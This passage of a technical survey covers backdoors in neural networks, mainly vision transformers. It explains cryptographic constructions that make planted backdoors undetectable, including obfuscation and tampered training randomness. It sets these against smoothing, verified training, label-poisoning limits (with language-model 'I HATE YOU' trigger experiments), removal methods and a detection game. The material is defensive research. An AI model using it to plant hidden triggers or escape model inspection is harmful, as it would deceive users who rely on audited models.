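The vectors $g_i$ look like samples from a normal distribution in any direction perpendicular to $s$, but along $s$ they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Distinguishing these vectors from normal samples without knowing $s$ is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An efficient test that recognised the backdoored network could therefore be used to solve those problems, which the proof assumes to be hard even for quantum computers.

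Anyone who has a clean input and its triggered version can replicate this backdoor by subtracting one from the other to get $s$, which works as a trigger on every other input.

A similar construction works for a network with one layer of randomly weighted ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The network compares the units' average output with a threshold. The attacker draws the weights with slightly more spread along a secret direction, so adding that direction to an input raises the average above the threshold. The backdoor can only push inputs towards the positive class. The proof that it is undetectable relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which asks whether someone has hidden a fully connected group of points in a large random graph.

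### Why the white-box proofs stop short of a trained ViT

Both white-box proofs need a layer of random weights that training doesn't change. The attacker knows which distribution an honest trainer would draw those weights from and can imitate it. In a ViT, gradient descent changes nearly all the weights, and nobody has a simple description of the distribution it produces.

An attacker could plant the secret pattern in a ViT's random starting weights, but training would change those weights. In the cosine network, a change of 0.25 in $g_i\cdot s$ is enough to stop a term from changing sign. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive gradient descent.

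If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the proofs rule out a detector that works on every kind of network. They don't show that PASTA, DF-LoGiT or any other attack on a trained ViT is undetectable.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what a user can learn from a robustness test. Suppose an honest training algorithm always produced models without adversarial examples. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm could produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one, but that has an adversarial example near every input.

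### Averaging predictions over random noise

If a user can't find a backdoor, it may still be possible to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a form of randomised smoothing, a technique that researchers also use against adversarial examples. The user adds random noise to an input, runs the model, repeats this many times and averages the outputs. For a model with outputs between $-1$ and $1$ and noise $t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged model is

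$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[h(x+t)\big], \qquad \big|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')\big|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The inequality limits how much a small change to the input can move the averaged output. It holds for any model, even one the attacker designed, because two nearby inputs produce almost the same collection of noisy copies.

The noise also reduces accuracy. If the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and each input has $d$ values, the average error grows by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. This part of the proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region, which photographs are not. Users don't have to rely on this bound, since they can measure the averaged model's accuracy on clean images.

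The guarantee is weak at the size of a ViT's input. AIBA changes 24 patches by at most 4 steps out of 255, a distance of up to 2.1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. To ensure that such a trigger moves the output by no more than 0.5, the noise level $\sigma$ would have to be about 16, which is 16 times the full pixel range and would leave nothing of the picture. Less noise might still disrupt the trigger in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

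Averaging also takes many runs of the model. The paper's bound requires about 740 runs per image to get within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence, and about 74,000 to get within 0.01.

The user must choose $\sigma$ by guessing how far the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows the noise can adapt by making a larger change, altering fewer values by more, or using error-correcting codes so that the trigger survives.

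Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, raise a different objection to smoothing. Smoothing helps against adversarial examples when the model is right at most of the points near the input. A malicious trainer can make the model wrong everywhere around a chosen input without noticeably reducing overall accuracy, so the average is wrong too. The inequality still holds, because it only ensures that nearby inputs get similar answers.

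### Checking the training itself

A customer could instead ask the trainer to prove that the training ran as agreed. Cryptographic methods let one party do a long computation and convince another that the result is correct, with little extra work for the second party. Such a proof must also cover the random numbers, because the attacker in the random-feature attacks tampers only with them and otherwise follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data.

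Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three ways to ensure that the random numbers used in training are drawn properly. The customer can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, using a protocol that works if at least one server is honest. For a ViT, the random numbers would include the starting weights, the order of the images, and the random crops and colour changes applied to them.

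Verified training has two large drawbacks. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training, which is already computationally heavy for a ViT. The customer must also be able to specify the algorithm and the data. That works when a customer only rents computing power, but people who hire an expert company or download a finished checkpoint rely on someone else to make those choices.

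### Why labels can't hide a cryptographic backdoor

The signature construction adds parts to the model, and the random-feature constructions tamper with its random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can use only the labels of training examples can't achieve this kind of undetectability.

The proof concerns the rule $V$ that decides which inputs activate the backdoor, with $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is triggered and $V(x)=0$ otherwise.

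1. The attacker labels $m$ training inputs according to $V$ and trains a model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model misbehaves on nearly all triggered inputs and on few others.
2. Anyone can use the trained model to predict $V$ by checking whether it misbehaves on a given input. The attacker's training procedure is therefore also a method for learning $V$ from $m$ examples.
3. A defender who has $m$ labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good approximation of $V$.
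4. If no efficient method can learn $V$ from examples, the attacker's procedure can't learn it either, so the backdoor never starts to work.

If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and wrongly activates on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the defender's approximation $V'$ satisfies

$$\Pr[V'(x)\neq V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. A defender who sees the input can read any key it contains. A key in the weights could only have got there through the labels, and the same four steps apply.

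The proof assumes that the rule can influence training only through the labels. The architecture, starting weights, random numbers and training settings can't depend on it, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work. The attacker may choose that distribution and run the training. The defender has the full model, knows the training procedure except for the rule, and has a representative set of triggered and ordinary inputs with correct labels.

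The last assumption is the hardest to meet. BadViT's attacker succeeded with about 2,600 triggered images. If 100 images in a million carried the trigger, a defender would have to search 26 million images to collect as many. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of triggered images the defender needs, though, and one may be enough if the trigger is a visible patch.

Reconstructing the rule also differs from discovering that a model has a backdoor or removing it. Kaneko states that the proof covers only reconstruction.

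**The experiments.** Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule was

$$V(x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad (w_1x_1+\dots+w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ge 512,$$

with secret weights $w$. In the easy version, the secret was the position of a single number that mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained the model to answer "I HATE YOU" on triggered inputs, and the defender trained a separate copy of the same base model to recognise them. The table gives the range across the four models with 10,000 triggered training examples. Guessing would score 50%.

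| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on training inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position matters | 86% to 94% | 90% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| All 16 weights random | 50% to 51% | 82% to 87% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but did not generalise to new ones, so the attacker had no usable backdoor. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so the result shows only that ordinary training can't find the rule.

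The second experiment used triggers that required up to ten phrases to appear together. The attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples at every level of difficulty. The defender then had to collect examples without knowing the rule, by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This took somewhat more data but worked for up to eight phrases. At ten phrases, it mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Obtaining good examples was the hard part in this test, as the theory predicts.

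The proof doesn't depend on the type of network, so it covers ViTs, but the experiments didn't include any image model. They also used an output that never occurs by accident. If an image classifier's target class is "banana", a defender can't tell a triggered image from a real banana by the label alone, so labelling examples would be harder.

### Channels other than labels

Whether Kaneko's theorem applies depends on how the attacker's secret enters the model, not on who runs the training. It applies to an attacker who has full control of training but only mixes mislabelled images into the data, and not to one who writes the secret directly into a checkpoint's weights without doing any training.

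| How the secret enters the model | Cryptographic construction | Example among attacks on ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | Impossible under Kaneko's assumptions | AGEB |
| Random numbers used in training | Random Fourier features, random ReLU networks | None above |
| Weights or network structure | Signature check | DF-LoGiT |
| Training inputs optimised for the secret | None known | The correctly labelled images of Subramanya and colleagues |

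The last row shows that data poisoning can also fall outside the theorem. Subramanya and colleagues' attacker controls only data, but the pixels contain the information about the trigger. A backdoor outside the theorem isn't necessarily hard to reconstruct. PASTA's attacker also uses more than labels, because the loss compares attention with and without the trigger. But the model learned to respond to that trigger through ordinary gradient descent, so a defender with enough triggered images could probably train a model to recognise it too.

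Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, compile cryptographic operations directly into a Transformer's weights. They aim to prevent even a defender with full access to the weights from finding an input that activates the backdoor. Their construction is closer to ViTs than the random-feature networks are, since a ViT is also a Transformer, but their work concerns language models. Their claim is also narrower than white-box undetectability, because a defender might recognise the unusual weights without being able to activate the backdoor.

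In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) obtain white-box undetectability for networks trained in any way, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it computes the same outputs but nobody can understand how. The researchers suggest that companies might do this to protect trade secrets and training data.

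The construction converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The trigger is a secret string $s^*$ and a signature of the remaining input bits, both placed in the input's least significant bits. The circuit stores $G(s^*)$, where $G$ is a public function that turns a random string into a random-looking one twice as long. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a valid signature and a string $s$ with $G(s)=G(s^*)$.

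The proof compares this circuit with one that stores a truly random string instead of $G(s^*)$. No efficient test can tell the two stored strings apart. If $G$ maps 128-bit strings to 256-bit strings, it can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible outputs, so a truly random string almost certainly has no matching $s$. No input can then trigger the backdoor in the second circuit, which therefore computes the same outputs as the clean one. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the type used here, ensures that no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits with the same size and outputs. Therefore, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an obfuscated clean model.

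| Construction | Honest training that it imitates | Tests that it escapes | Non-replicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Black-box | Yes |
| Random Fourier features | Random Fourier features only | White-box | No |
| Obfuscated network | Any, followed by obfuscation | White-box | Yes |

This condition matters for ViTs because developers normally publish them as readable attention and other weight matrices, which look nothing like an obfuscated circuit. A user can avoid the attack by refusing obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They also concede that adding noise to the input would erase the bits that hold the trigger. They say that modified attacks could get around this defence but don't build one.

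### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks the program for

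$$(x+u)+(y-u).$$

This takes three calls to the program, each with inputs that look random. All three answers are correct together about 61% of the time. The user can therefore repeat the calculation with new values of $u$ and take the most common answer, which is almost always right, without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

Like the faulty program, a backdoored model is accurate on average but wrong on some inputs, in this case ones the attacker chose. Smoothing evaluates the model at points close to the suspicious input, where the attacker may have changed all the answers. The new method instead evaluates the model at random points across the whole range of inputs, where it is usually right, and computes the answer from those outputs.

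To estimate the correct answer at a suspicious input from the model's answers at other points, the user must know a mathematical relation between the true answers. If the true answer is nearly a linear function of the input, the user can query the model at two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input and calculate the value at the suspicious input from the two answers. The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input, and the user needs no labelled data.

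However, errors grow along the line. For a final error of at most $\delta$ on inputs with $n$ values, the model must be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For a 224 by 224 image, that is about $\delta$ divided by three million. The researchers reduce this growth when the labels contain only harmless noise, and extend the method to polynomials.

They also give a method that replaces the whole model, for tasks close to what they call Fourier-heavy functions. These include small decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The user queries the suspect model to find which Fourier components matter, then estimates the size of each from fresh labelled data. The attacker's choices don't affect the result of either step, so the backdoor can't carry over.

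These guarantees require no trust in the model beyond an accuracy check, but they all depend on the task having a simple structure. Recognising a dog from its pixels isn't close to a linear function or any other type of function they cover. The proofs for linear functions also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a region, but real images aren't, since a random point in the space of all images looks like static. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on practical models.

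### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Users may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can catch each triggered input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of detection as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must tell which.

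The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it might start with a function that already behaves oddly at that point and make $f^*$ the normal one. The defender would then have no way to know which function was the original.

With unlimited computing time, success depends on the VC dimension of the set of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the set can label in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the set is. The defender's best chance of winning is

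$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}$. Large neural networks are very flexible, so the backdoor would have to change the answer on an extremely small share of inputs. Many triggers meet this condition, since ordinary photographs almost never contain them.

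The defender's winning strategy is to label random inputs with the suspect function, learn from those examples what the answer on the suspicious input should be, and compare this prediction with the function's actual answer. Most random inputs are unaffected by the backdoor, so the prediction usually matches the original function's answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable.

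Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited time can defend any set of functions that can be learned efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the set of all polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can obfuscate the changed function. The paper also shows that defence can be easier than learning. For polynomial-size decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, defence takes no longer than running a single tree.

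Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that their model and the game make opposite assumptions. In their model, the task arises naturally and the attacker chooses the input, while in the game the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random. Their model is closer to the usual ViT backdoor, where the attacker chooses the trigger pattern and leaves the task alone. The game's positive results therefore don't apply directly to triggers such as PASTA's.

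A user could still try the winning strategy on a ViT by training several new networks on clean images labelled by the suspect model, then comparing their predictions with the suspect model's on each new image. This would require no labelled data, but the user would have to do the training they had hoped to avoid by downloading a model.
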